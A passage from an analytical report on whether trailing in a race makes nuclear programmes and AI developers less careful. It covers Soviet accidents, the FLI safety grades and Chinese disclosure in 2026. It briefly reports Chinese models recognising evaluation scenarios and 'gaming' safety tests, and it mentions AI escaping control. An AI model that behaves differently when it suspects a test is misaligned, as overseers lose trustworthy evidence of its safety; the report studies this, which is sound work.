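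Safety at Mayak improved much earlier. The average worker received about 200 mSv a year or more until 1953, and doses then gradually fell, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*, a study of the closed city beside the plant. The United States still had far more bombs when doses began to fall. The worst years came just before and after the first Soviet bomb, which suggests that urgency and inexperience mattered more than the size of the gap.

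Mayak's managers also dumped radioactive waste in Lake Karachay, and they continued after the race had ended. In 1967, wind blew radioactive dust from the lake's dried-out bed across 1,800 square kilometres. Standring and colleagues report that the managers put about another 50 PBq into the lake in 1994. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the plant had stopped making weapons-grade plutonium in 1987.

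Ølgaard's full list of 54 reported events on Soviet and Russian nuclear ships, some of them doubtful, includes 13 in the 1960s, 22 in the 1970s and 17 in the 1980s. The number of events rose as the Soviet Union reached parity, but the fleet also grew, and each ship may have become safer. Reistad and Ølgaard (2006), in *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants*, found a marked fall in accidents over the previous two decades. But the Cold War ended and the fleet shrank in that period, so closing the gap may not explain the fall.

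When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union had more nuclear warheads than the United States. Operators were carrying out an overdue safety test and had switched off some of the reactor's protections to complete it. The reactor's design could also cause a sudden power surge at low output. Specialists knew about this flaw but had not properly warned the operators. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months, and the government announced the accident only after Sweden detected the fallout.

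Chernobyl was a civilian power station, so parity in weapons might not have led its managers to run it more safely. Its design also descended from the reactors that the Soviet Union had built to make plutonium during the race to catch up, and choices made in a hurry can remain dangerous long afterwards.

### Being behind, keeping secrets and meeting the plan

Being behind is only one possible explanation for these accidents. Officials who worked in secret did not have to answer to the people they endangered, and the Soviet system rewarded managers for meeting targets on time.

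| Case | Position in the race | Secrecy | Known pressure to meet a target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanford, 1948 | Only country with the bomb | Secret plant | Production goals |
| Mayak, 1949–51 | Behind | Secret plant | First bomb, then production goals |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Ahead | Secret test, but the harm soon became public | None documented |
| R-16, 1960 | Behind | Hidden until 1989 | 7 November |
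| K-19, 1961 | Behind | Hidden until 1990 | Reported hurry to finish the submarine |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Ahead, but didn't know it | Military role hidden until the 1990s | None documented |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Roughly level in weapons | Design flaw hidden from operators | Overdue test |

Secrecy was present in every case, but the country responsible was behind in only three. This doesn't prove that secrecy was the main cause, since something went wrong in all of these cases. The Soviet programme to put a man in space was also secret and in a hurry, but its engineers were more careful. In September 1960 Soviet leaders planned a flight for December, to beat the Americans. After the R-16 disaster, which delayed the work, officials and engineers asked to fly two more test spacecraft first. Both missions failed, and Yuri Gagarin did not fly until April 1961. The Soviet Union was ahead in space,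 which fits the view that the country in the lead can be more careful. Its engineers also knew that the death of the first man in space would be a national humiliation.

Both sides were under pressure to meet targets. The review of Brown's book in Physics World describes managers at both Mayak and Hanford who promised the public that all was well and intimidated whistle-blowers. Brown also found that contractors at Hanford silenced staff in the 1990s so that executives could meet deadlines and collect bonuses. By then the plant was cleaning up waste and was no longer in a race.

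Being behind the West probably made Soviet programmes more dangerous partly through unrealistic deadlines and secrecy. The gap gave leaders a reason to set those deadlines, and secrecy protected them from blame when people died. A captain who reported a damaged cooling system would have delayed a submarine that the leaders badly wanted. The gap made that delay more serious, but leaders who welcomed bad news might still have had the submarine repaired.

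### What carries over to AI

These cases show that a capable and hostile state that is behind may expose its own people to great danger even when its rulers are not about to lose office. The Soviet Union took these risks in projects that had a real chance of success, as the model predicts for a state moderately far behind. But the risks didn't always save time. Processing fuel early probably gave Moscow plutonium sooner, whereas the submarine K-19 spent 1962 to 1964 having its reactors replaced.

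Nearly all the victims were Soviet citizens, so the risks fell mostly on the country that took them. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a state that is behind would treat an AI disaster that could destroy its own government along with its rival's. They also involve physical materials that spread by wind and water and that inspectors could measure afterwards. An AI system that escaped its developer could copy itself onto computers in other countries and might go unnoticed until it did harm.

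The Soviet Union also fell behind for different reasons. It started its bomb programme later than the United States, and the war had killed about 25 million of its people and ruined much of its industry. None of these accidents followed a sudden loss of technology it already had, as would happen to Chinese companies if Washington cut off their access to rented chips, so these cases can't show whether tightening controls on a country that is behind makes it more reckless.

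Private companies build most of China's leading AI models, and anyone can download and test many of them, whereas nobody outside the Soviet military could inspect the laboratory at Sverdlovsk. The Soviet record would be a closer guide if Beijing responded to tighter controls by moving its most advanced AI work into secret state laboratories with fixed deadlines.

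## How US AI companies behave when they trail

US AI companies are the closest present-day evidence of how laggards behave. They work under the same laws and can buy the same chips, but some trail others. If falling behind makes developers take less care over safety, trailing companies should be less careful than leaders, and a company should become less careful as it falls behind. Trailing companies do have worse safety records on average, but the two with the best-documented histories did not steadily get worse as they fell behind.

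### Rank and grade

In 2026 the strongest models on public sale came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI trailed them, though how far is debatable. SpaceX now owns xAI, which trades as SpaceXAI. In SpaceX's own tests in September, its Grok 4.7 model beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on legal and chip-design tasks but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

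The most systematic comparison of safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection, using evidence up to 3 June. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The table also includes grades from the first edition, in 2024, taken from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

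| Company | Capability in 2026 | Grade, 2024 | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Leading | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Leading | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Leading | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Trailing | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | Trailing | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |

All three leaders scored higher than both trailing companies. If safety were unrelated to capability, this would still happen one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose the bottom two out of five. The four foreign companies in the Index, three Chinese and one French, also trail the leaders, and none of them scored above 0.88. With all nine included, the three leaders would take the top three places by chance only one time in 84.

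Rank still leaves a lot of the variation in scores unexplained. Meta and xAI are both behind, but Meta scored 0.67 points higher than xAI, about the same as the difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The grades also measure openness as much as care. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies publish, and it acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it can't judge how well a company protects its model weights. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would get much the same grade as one that doesn't test. The institute also sends each company a survey and counts a reply in the company's favour. This year, for the first time, xAI didn't reply.

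### Frameworks, tests and release dates

All five American companies in the Index have now published a safety framework, a document that says which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company would do about them. Leaders and laggards now differ in the quality of their frameworks rather than in whether they have one. The reviewers gave Anthropic's a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. They found no procedure in xAI's framework for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a danger threshold, so the thresholds don't bind the company.

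The reviewers gave the three leaders a C+ each for testing their models for risks, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. No company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help people cause serious harm.

Companies rarely publish how long they test a model before releasing it, and the time between releases is a poor substitute. For example, Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and Grok 4.7 followed 40 days later. But xAI built Grok 4.7 on a new base model, so it probably developed the two in parallel.

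The leaders also did not choose all of their extra testing. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's abilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

### xAI

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version by 10 May, but missed the deadline (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July it released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

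Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, citing the watchdog AI Lab Watch, reports that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and almost immediately broke it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The policy allowed xAI to release a model that lied in just under half of the cases on MASK, a test of honesty. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls thresholds like this "near-meaningless".

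The OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026) reports that Grok produced more than a million sexualised images, including manipulated pictures of minors, and that former employees blamed the weakening of safety measures, which Musk had reportedly encouraged. In June 2026 a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). No court has yet tested his claim.

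xAI was close to the front when it skipped the system card for Grok 4, which led several public benchmarks when it came out. Haste to catch up probably played some part, but the timing suggests it wasn't the whole explanation.

xAI's safety documentation then improved. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. On 30 December, two days before the law took effect, xAI (2025) issued a framework in which it said it complied with the law. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reports tests for malicious use, loss of control, and help with weapons and hacking. xAI (2026) updated the framework again in June, and there is also a system card for Grok 4.6. SpaceX says that Grok 4.7 set records on two tests of whether a model blocks harmful requests in biology and hacking.

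Over roughly the same period, xAI's grade fell from a D to an F. The reviewers gave it an F for current harms, citing the sexualised images, and saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The June framework and the two latest models came out too late for the reviewers to consider. So a law got xAI to publish more, but the documents are weak evidence of how carefully it behaves.

### Meta

Meta lost its place near the front when its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. It then spent nine months rebuilding its AI development from scratch, according to Fortune (2026), and released Muse Spark in April 2026.

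Meta does not appear to have rushed the release of Muse Spark. On the day it came out, the company published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced a stricter framework covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta also published a *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, and later separately assessed a version of the model that runs several agents at once.

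Meta's next model was a harder test because it reached the framework's "high risk" threshold before safeguards were added, though not for loss of control. Meta disclosed this in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July. It added safeguards, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and released the model. Meta didn't need anyone outside the company to agree with that judgement, but it did at least find and publish an inconvenient result.

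Meta's safety grade rose from an F in 2024 to a D+ in 2026, and its rank has risen from sixth to fourth since the winter. Its safety practice therefore improved after it fell behind, contrary to the fear that trailing companies become more reckless, though it started from a very low base. The reviewers also criticized Meta for not disclosing its thresholds, giving its board no power over releases and enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that discourages staff from speaking out.

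Meta's money may partly explain this. A company that can afford to spend nine months rebuilding gains very little by saving a few weeks on tests. Meta says Muse Spark matches its previous model with less than a tenth of the computing power, so its progress came from better methods, which skipping safety work would not have produced.

### Microsoft

Microsoft took a cautious approach. Its own models are not at the frontier, and it advertises the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 as a strong performer at "a mid-weight price". On 14 September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

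Under the draft, Microsoft's AI must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if the AI completes the task. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft took five to six months to write. Microsoft therefore started in March or April, before the summer's incidents at OpenAI.

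A model that follows a rule like the last one will sometimes leave a job unfinished that a model without the rule would complete. Microsoft hasn't taken on that disadvantage yet, because the draft is still out for public consultation and the company intends it to guide models from 2027 onwards.

Microsoft can also move slowly because it sells OpenAI's models to its customers. In the theoretical models where danger peaks at a middling gap, a trailing company with little chance of winning has no reason to rush, and Microsoft fits that description better than xAI. The Index has no grade for Microsoft. It selects companies partly by how well their models rank, so it tends to miss those that have stopped competing for first place, which may be the more careful ones.

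### The leaders' own corners

The leading companies also have safety gaps, some of them serious. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic used to commit to such a pause but now commits only to considering one, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

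In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a laggard's carelessness does harm only by making the leader less careful. OpenAI's clause makes that effect company policy, since one reckless release by xAI or a Chinese developer could give OpenAI a reason to lower its own standards.

OpenAI told the Institute that it was already using the model widely within the company when outside testers finished their work. The Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before such use begins and end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind has no internal or external audit mechanism for its safety framework, and it is unclear which of its internal bodies could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

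OpenAI has had a dispute similar to the one over xAI's coding model. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused it of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only to models that can also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

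Anthropic, which has the best grade, said in a published risk report that misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm as of July 2026. METR reviewed the report in October and thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A weak model can do only limited harm even if its developer is careless, and the leading companies will be the first to build models that can do more. Anthropic with a C+ for safety could therefore be more dangerous than a company that got an F but whose models are a generation older.

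### Why trailing and carelessness might go together

The pattern in the grades could have causes other than rank. Weaker models need less testing, because a model that can't help anyone build a weapon is safe to release without elaborate safeguards. The experts grade every company against the same absolute standard, so a trailing company that tests less for this reason looks careless.

The companies also have different founders. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and they built the company around that concern. But Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his rivals, and xAI has the worst safety grade of any American company, so a founder's stated beliefs are a poor guide to how the company will behave.

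A company's age explains less than it seems to. xAI, founded in 2023, has had the least time to build a safety team, but Anthropic is only two years older and comes first. Meta trails despite having done AI research for more than a decade.

A company's customers may affect its behaviour more than whether it trails. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which want predictable software, whereas Meta and xAI put their chatbots into social networks, where harm to children and sexualised images are much more likely. Some customers also dislike safeguards, and SpaceXAI seems to be appealing to them when it promises in its card for Grok 4.6 that it will "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models".

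Following one company over time removes most of these differences, since its founders and customers stay roughly the same. xAI's grade fell while its documents improved, Meta improved after falling behind, and OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C while among the leaders. None of these changes closely follows the company's competitive position.

New regulation makes this comparison less reliable. California's law took effect during the period and European deadlines were approaching, so every company had a new reason to publish more. That could hide a decline in care at a company that was falling behind. The Index has had only four editions since 2024, each covering a different set of companies, so nobody can separate the effect of regulation from the effect of falling behind.

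### From companies to states

US AI companies that trail are a good guide to how Chinese developers will behave, because those developers are also private companies with investors, customers and rivals a few months ahead of them. The US companies' record suggests that some trailing developers will be reckless and others won't, depending partly on who runs them and on the law.

Trailing US companies are a poor guide to how Beijing would behave. A company that comes second in AI can still do well, and Microsoft and Meta earn most of their money elsewhere, but a government may see second place as a threat to its security. None of the trailing companies has been in that position, and none is known to have responded by stealing a rival's model or attacking its data centres, so their record is evidence only about corner-cutting.

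The American laggards also have plenty of chips. SpaceX acquired several AI data centres along with xAI, and Meta is one of the largest buyers of computing power in the world. They trail because of their methods, staff and strategy, and can hope to catch up by improving these, as Meta has tried to do. Chip controls would deprive a Chinese company of something that such improvements can't replace. Mistral, the French company in the Index, is probably closer to that situation, since it has far less money and computing power than the American companies. It scored lowest of all nine, and its leaders play down the risks of advanced AI. But one company is too few to tell whether the shortage caused the attitude.

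xAI published its framework two days before a law required it to follow one. Washington and Sacramento can impose such rules on an American company that falls behind, but only Beijing can impose them on a Chinese one.

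## China's safety record and the signs to watch

Chinese developers have worked under American chip controls since October 2022. They published very little about safety for most of that time, then noticeably more in the autumn of 2026. If scarce chips made developers careless, their safety practice should instead have got worse as the controls tightened.

### Few published tests

SemiAnalysis looked for safety results for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026).

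| What the company published | Releases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety information, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| Nothing that the researchers could find | 813 | 94.9% |

The 3.6% that headlines quote is the sum of the first two rows, so most of those results came too late to inform anyone's decision to use the model at launch. But the companies may have run tests privately. The nine companies averaged about 95 of the 857 releases each, so many must have been small models or minor updates, for which an American developer might not publish a separate report either. The count also excludes American companies, so it doesn't show how far behind the Chinese ones are.

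These totals cover the whole period, so they can't show a trend. There is also no useful earlier baseline, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the controls began and Chinese labs then scrambled to build their own models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

Other evidence from these years is mixed. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the developers of one Chinese safety benchmark launched in September 2023 last added models to it in January 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, kept updating its own benchmark every quarter. But ChinAI found that CAICT's May 2025 update reported only how often models state falsehoods, although the benchmark had once covered topics such as whether models seek power. A chip shortage hardly explains these lapses, because testing finished models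 takes little computing power and the testers weren't racing anyone.

Over the same period, Chinese companies and institutions promised more. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, described Chinese safety commitments that resembled Western ones. A month later, China launched a network of organisations as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are at universities, so the count is weak evidence of what companies do.

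Tests of the models were less encouraging. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### What changed in the autumn of 2026

Zhipu moved first. By 10 September it was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages and had carried out security reviews before publishing the weights, according to the Bloomberg opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). This is a real precaution for an open model, because a company can't take weights back once people have downloaded them.

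Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on 23 October. That cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one.

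Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. Thorbecke writes that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of the most serious risks. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data it trained Hy4 on (Chang, 2026, *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*).

The card's timing makes it weaker evidence of caution. Tencent (2026) released a preview of Hy4 for anyone to download on 28 August. When it launched the full model on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days". The preview came less than two months after the previous model, Hy3, and Caixin's *Tencent Unveils Larger AI Model in Bid to Close Gap With Rivals* (2026) describes this as a faster release cycle in a fierce domestic race. Tencent was releasing models faster while it disclosed more.

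DeepSeek commissioned an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Thorbecke doesn't name the tester or give the result, and V4 Pro had been in use since at least June, so a test this autumn would have come too late to influence its release. The result may also be hard to trust. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. In one test, V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional.

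The government changed its language too. In September it issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which explicitly adds loss of control to the risks it covers, Thorbecke writes. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. The *Qiushi* article didn't call for slowing down, and in September the foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). That month Beijing also agreed with Washington to hold regular talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

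Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, but an earlier plan for a standalone AI law seemed to stall. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, one influential policy expert disputed that it had stalled in two newspaper essays and argued that the approach was shifting towards updates across existing laws. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that avoids new binding laws and instead updates its AI safety governance framework each year. The announcement is therefore a weak sign until a draft appears.

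Nearly all of this happened before the November tightening took effect, so it can't be a reaction to the tightening. For most of 2026, Washington had been licensing H200 sales to Chinese companies.

### Why companies became more careful

Domestic regulation can explain a Chinese company's content filters but not a test of whether its model could escape human control. Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules, as Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) heard repeatedly at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. People close to the regulators told them that "safety" in China mostly meant security and control of information (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

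China's AI rules may be broadening. Concordia AI reports that in September the regulator drew attention to loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the draft of China's new rules on ethics reviews told institutions to set up ethics committees only "where conditions permit", and that the new rules drop this phrase. Developers could be getting ready for stricter rules.

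Foreign customers give Chinese companies a reason to publish their safety practices. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese users pay little for text models, so a growing share of developers' revenue comes from abroad. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is considering disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models. An outside safety evaluation would reassure nervous American buyers. Tencent has a further motive because it is lobbying Washington to reverse an official designation it considers unjustified.

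Their models had also become more dangerous. A developer with little reason to worry about a model that scores 33% on a hacking test has good reason to worry about one that would score 90.5%. This explanation fits the companies' actions, because Moonshot and Tencent both restricted training data about hacking, the area where their models had improved or public alarm was greatest.

Publicity probably affected the timing. Reuters reported the SemiAnalysis count on 9 October, and Tencent's long system card appeared about a month later, around the time Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. But Zhipu's staged release came before the count, so embarrassment over the count can't explain that release.

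The best explanation seems to be that Chinese companies took safety measures because their models had become more capable, and published them because of foreign customers. Neither reason has much to do with how far behind China is. Chinese developers might have become careful sooner, or more thoroughly, with more chips, but there is no comparison group to check this against.

There is some evidence that being behind affects how the Chinese government regulates AI. In 2023, when China was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, the State Council told regulators to take a light approach, as Graylin and colleagues describe. After the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, Chinese leaders showed new confidence and promised to create and improve AI laws, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). This suggests that Beijing regulates more when it feels secure, and that a wider gap would make it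 more lenient. But officials announced the latest plans for a law in the autumn of 2026, when most estimates showed China falling further behind.

### Whether scarce chips squeeze safety work

At the Shanghai conference, several Chinese developers said that if the United States really cared about safety, it would make more computing power available, because labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. Some said that American restrictions leave them with less for testing and evaluation.

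These developers want more chips, so they have a reason to say this. The same people described the existing safety rules as a burden, which suggests that they wouldn't spend extra chips on safety unless someone made them. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose September post Zhang translated, blamed competition rather than chips, writing that because everyone else was racing, he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

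Their claim is weak for pre-release tests, which by Scott Alexander's figures cost a thousandth or less of a leading American lab's training budget. If a Chinese lab has 3.5 times less compute and trains a correspondingly smaller model, the same tests would still cost it at most 0.35% of its budget.

The claim is stronger for research on making AI controllable, which competes for the same chips as research on making it more capable. In Gan's model of the industry, a company spends 5% of its compute on safety research. If that company loses half its compute, as Rhodium expects Chinese firms to under strict enforcement, it must raise the share to 10% to do the same amount of safety work. Engineers are scarce too. Developers told Graylin and colleagues that adapting models to Chinese-made chips takes a lot of engineering time, which then can't be spent on safety.

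The safety improvements of autumn 2026 needed few chips. Leaving hacking material out of the training data, releasing weights in stages and paying an outside tester all take time or reduce performance, but they use hardly any compute. Concordia found that safety against loss of control, which probably needs much more research, was stagnating. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern.

Giving safety a low priority would limit safety research just as a chip shortage would. In November 2025 CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, and Graylin and colleagues found it largely absent from developers' priorities in July 2026. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the ten companies that received H200 licences with those that didn't. If chips were the obstacle, the licensed companies should have expanded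 their safety research. Nobody has published such a comparison.

### Eight signs that a state is trading safety for speed

Outsiders rarely see a company skip a test, so they rely on indirect signs. Each sign in the table has a current reading that can serve as a baseline for judging the effect of the November tightening.

| Sign | Where to look | Reading in December 2026 | How it could mislead |
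| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter time from training to release | System cards and launch dates | Training dates are rarely public. Tencent's last two launches came 53 and 68 days after the one before | Companies develop several models at once, and a preview may or may not count as a launch |
| Fewer safety results at launch | A repeat of the SemiAnalysis count | 9 of 857 up to mid-September, with better examples since | Companies may test in private, or publish only the easy tests |
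| Smaller share of compute for safety | Company disclosures | Unknown. More papers are appearing | Universities produce much of the research |
| Faster release of weights | Sites where people download models | Zhipu releases in stages, and Alibaba keeps its strongest model closed | A company may hold back weights to make money |
| Licensing waivers | Regulators' notices and the public registry of models | No public sign of any | Officials can relax checks informally, and the checks mostly concern content |
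| Secret state projects | Ownership records, state purchasing, researchers who stop publishing | No visible national project, but DeepSeek is now partly state-owned | A well-hidden project leaves few traces |
| Worse treatment of safety researchers | Their publications, travel and jobs | Concordia AI staff visited OpenAI in October | Beijing may tolerate only the researchers who help its diplomacy |
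| Worse results in independent tests | Concordia AI, CAISI and the UK's AISI | Better safeguards against misuse, no progress on loss of control | Models may recognise the tests, and stronger models score as riskier |

The share of compute would be the most useful of these because it measures the trade-off directly. A company could report the chip-hours it uses for safety research as a percentage of all its research computing, and an auditor could check the figure. But neither Chinese nor American companies publish this regularly. Until they do, observers have to use substitutes such as ByteDance's new safety department, which Concordia AI reported in October. Its staff might study loss of control or might mostly remove forbidden content.

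Companies also have a reason to hide bad results. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) points out that reporting a failure makes everyone safer but hurts the company that reports it and may show attackers where it is weak. A sudden fall in published failures could therefore mean that a company's models have improved or that the company is under more pressure. A sacrifice that competitors can see, such as Moonshot's lower hacking score, is harder to fake than a long report.

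Licensing is a weaker sign in China than it would be in a country with an independent safety evaluator. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to test advanced models, but it also builds its own, and Graylin and colleagues saw little public evidence that it can demand access to a competitor's model before release. Beijing could therefore keep every licence requirement in force without anyone checking models for the most serious dangers. According to ChinAI, CAICT invites companies to register for its safety assessments, so the number that volunteer each year would be a useful supplement to the registry.

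State projects are hard to see by design, but a few steps toward one would be visible. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* concludes that private companies, not the state, drive development. It would be worrying if leading researchers left those companies for state laboratories and stopped publishing. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments are already seeking shares in AI start-ups, though companies that want to expand abroad often resist. State ownership could also make a company safer, because a company that expects the state to rescue it has less reason to risk a rushed release.

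Beijing's export controls make several signs harder to interpret. In July, officials were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, and in October Concordia AI argued that the resulting controls would not end open weights. If Concordia is wrong and companies stop publishing weights, foreign testers will lose much of their access. That would look like growing secrecy about danger even if Beijing only wanted to protect valuable technology.

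Liu, a researcher, was able to criticise the AI race in a post that spread widely, although he left one thought unfinished because he was worried about the censors. His criticism of Anthropic suited Beijing, so the post is a poor test of how much dissent Beijing allows. A better test would be how it treats an insider who accuses a Chinese company of skipping safety work. An expert draft of China's AI law would protect such whistleblowers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. If the final law does too, that would be good evidence that Beijing wants to hear bad news.

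### What each view predicts after November 2026

The November rule should reduce the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Data-centre operators that already serve them have until mid-February 2027 to get licences. The three views of the capability gap predict different results.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a wider gap makes both sides more careful until the leader takes every precaution. At enmity 0.5, widening the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.8 and the other side's from 0.3 to 0.4. If a large lead does make the race safer, we would expect Chinese safety practice to hold steady or improve and American companies to take more time. If falling behind makes a state take more risks, we would expect Chinese practice to get worse, especially soon after a sudden loss. If the danger peaks at a medium-sized gap, the result depends on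 how far behind each developer is.

| Signs | A large lead is safer | A state left behind takes more risks | The danger peaks at a middling gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to release, results at launch, release of weights | Steady or more careful | Less careful within months of losing chips | Less careful only at companies still close to the front |
| Share of compute for safety | Steady or higher | Lower | Lower only at companies still close to the front |
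| Waivers, secret projects, treatment of researchers | Little change | Worse | Worse only if Beijing thinks that rushing could win |
| Independent tests | Steady or better | Worse than greater capability would explain | Worst for companies close to the front |
| American developers' testing and delays | Longer | No clear prediction | Longer once the gap is wide |

A simple before-and-after comparison would be unreliable because too much else is changing. China may pass its AI law, and Washington may require disclosure from users of Chinese models. Either change would raise the number of published results, whatever happens to the chips. Washington's crackdown on distillation could slow Chinese developers at the same time.

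Comparing Chinese companies with one another would be better, because the rule affects them unequally. Moonshot has allegedly used advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, while Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's chips, according to Graylin and colleagues. Both face the same Chinese regulators, foreign buyers and public debate. If losing chips makes developers careless, Moonshot's safety practices should get worse compared with Zhipu's after February. If both improve at the same rate, scarcity probably isn't driving their behaviour.

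Two companies are too few to settle the matter, since a new chief executive or a single bad model could change either one. A comparison of all nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count, ranked by how much they depend on rented American chips, would be better. Even then, if each company released three major models in six months, there would be only 27 to examine. If the share with safety results at launch fell from half to a quarter, the fall would be about twice the standard error, which is only just distinguishable from chance. A smaller fall would not be distinguishable.

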